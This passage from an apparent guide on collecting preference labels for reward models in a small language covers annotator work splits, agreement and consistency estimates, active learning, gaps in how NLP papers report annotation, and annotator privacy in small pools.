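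With three annotators and 1,900 labels each, a project could divide each person's work as follows:

- 200 pairs that all three annotators judge
- 1,600 pairs that nobody else judges
- 100 repeats of pairs the same person has already judged

This plan covers 5,000 different pairs, compared with 1,800 if all three annotators judged the same pairs with the same number of repeats. The 200 shared pairs give an estimate of how often two annotators agree, with a margin of about 6 percentage points. With 20 shared pairs, the margin would be about 19 points.

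The project should choose the shared pairs at random from the kinds of pair it wants to learn about, because agreement will look too low if it shares only difficult ones. It should also mix the shared pairs in with the others, so that annotators do not take special care over them. To compare agreement on grammar with agreement on forms of address, it needs enough shared pairs of each kind.

Showing annotators some pairs twice measures their consistency. With 100 repeats, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points for someone who agrees with their earlier choice 68% of the time. That is enough to distinguish the nurse, at 52%, from the teacher, at 82%, but not to rank two careful annotators. The two answers should appear in a new random order when a pair is repeated. If some repeats come later the same day and others weeks later, the difference between the two agreement rates shows how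 much an annotator's state affects their choices.

With three annotators, permanently reserving one for a held-out-annotator test raises the standard error for formality from 0.29 to about 0.36. The project can avoid this increase by leaving out each person in turn and then training the final model on everyone's labels. With ten annotators, reserving one raises the standard error only from 0.16 to 0.17, so the project can keep a permanent test annotator. This person can also compare answers from the trained policy, which may contain patterns that never appeared in the training pairs.

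### Choosing what to ask, and whom

A project can get more from each label through active learning, which means choosing pairs while the labelling is under way. A label on an evenly matched pair gives almost three times as much information as a label on a pair where one answer has a 90% chance of being preferred.

This works only if the current predictions are reasonable. If the teacher has supplied all the early labels, the reward model predicts with 90% confidence that the formal answer will win. An active learner will then rarely choose pairs about formality, so the boatbuilder may see few of them after joining. Some evenly matched pairs are also uninformative, such as two equally bad translations. Choosing a fixed share of pairs at random, perhaps a third, limits both problems and provides an unbiased sample for measuring agreement.

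Choosing annotators by their estimated reliability is riskier. In the earlier example with grammar and formality, the reliability model gave the boatbuilder's labels very little weight because of a disagreement about politeness. A project that always asks the most informative annotator would soon ask only the teacher. The teacher's labels would then dominate the rewards, which would make the boatbuilder look even less reliable.

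If the goal is to estimate the community's average preference, the project should usually ask whoever has answered least. When the estimate averages J people equally, person j contributes σ²/(J²mⱼ) to its variance, where mⱼ is the number of labels they have given and σ² is the noise variance of a single label. One more label from them therefore reduces the variance by σ²/(J²mⱼ(mⱼ + 1)). If one annotator has given 400 labels and another 20, the next label from the second reduces the variance about 380 times as much as one from the first. A simple compromise is to let the algorithm choose most of the questions and to assign annotators by quota. The project can still stop asking people who answer repeated pairs inconsistently or who get questions with undisputed answers wrong.

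### What papers leave out

Other researchers can check how a project divided its work only if it publishes the details, and many papers do not. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract information on 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language-technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. On a hand-checked sample, the model matched the answers people had agreed on 79.9% of the time, while two people working separately agreed with each other 79.2% of the time.

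| Detail | Share of tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| How the project recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items annotated | 86.0% |
| Annotation guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Readers can usually find out how large a dataset is, but in three-quarters of cases they can't find out how well its annotators knew the language. The true reporting rates may be even lower, because the researchers found papers by searching titles and abstracts for words about annotation. They did not record the language of each dataset, so the audit can't be used to tell whether reporting is better or worse for small languages. Projects may also have attended to details that they did not report.

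Papers that used annotators to evaluate models reported less than those that created datasets. Reporting improved over the period, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that a checklist introduced at major conferences in 2022 caused a substantial immediate improvement.

They recommend reporting all of the details in the table, as well as the number of annotators, the number per item, their pay and the quality controls. For a small language's preference data, a useful minimum is more specific:

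| What to publish | What it allows others to do |
|---|---|
| A persistent code for the annotator on every label | Test a model on unseen people and calculate clustered standard errors |
| The number of labels from each person | See whether one person dominates the data |
| Annotators' dialects and proficiency | See whose usage the data may miss |
| All labels before filtering, including ties, repeats and rejected pairs | Measure how much speakers disagreed |

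None of this requires extra annotation, but the project has to plan for it. A labelling company may delete or merge its workers' codes, so the contract should require it to keep them.

### Privacy in a pool of three

In a small community, details recorded about annotators can identify them. The label "annotator 2, fluent, island variety" doesn't include a name, but if only a few islanders work with computers, their neighbours may know who the annotator is. A persistent code then links that person to thousands of judgements, perhaps including opinions about religion, politics or which jokes are offensive.

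Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that demands for better reporting should not push researchers to collect sensitive personal data unnecessarily, and that reports should respect annotators' privacy and consent. Removing names is not enough to protect annotators in a tiny pool. Leaving out the boatbuilder's dialect may not help either, because the boatbuilder's consistent avoidance of the polite "you" reveals it.

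Even averages can reveal individual annotators' choices. If a project reports that its three annotators picked the formal answer 57% of the time on the shared pairs, one of them, a teacher who picked it 90% of the time, can work out that the other two averaged about 40%. With only two annotators, each could calculate the other's rate exactly. Reporting a unanimous vote on a sensitive question reveals everyone's answer.

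A project can reduce these risks, but each measure removes something that researchers could use. Describing dialects only for the pool as a whole prevents others from comparing the labels of different dialect speakers. Giving the same person different codes for different topics prevents tests that leave out all of that person's labels. A project can also withhold sensitive pairs, or keep the individual labels private and let approved researchers run tests on them. The last option is probably the best default for a pool of three, because it keeps the codes and the unfiltered labels available for those tests.

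Annotators should make this choice before they start work. A general promise of anonymity would mislead them, so the project should explain that people in their community may recognise them, show them what a published record would look like, and let them refuse publication without losing the job. It should also explain that if they withdraw later, deleting their labels from the dataset will not remove their influence from models already trained on it. Some speakers may prefer to be credited by name for their work on the language. If only one of three annotators wants to be named, the project has to consider whether naming that person would help readers identify the other two.
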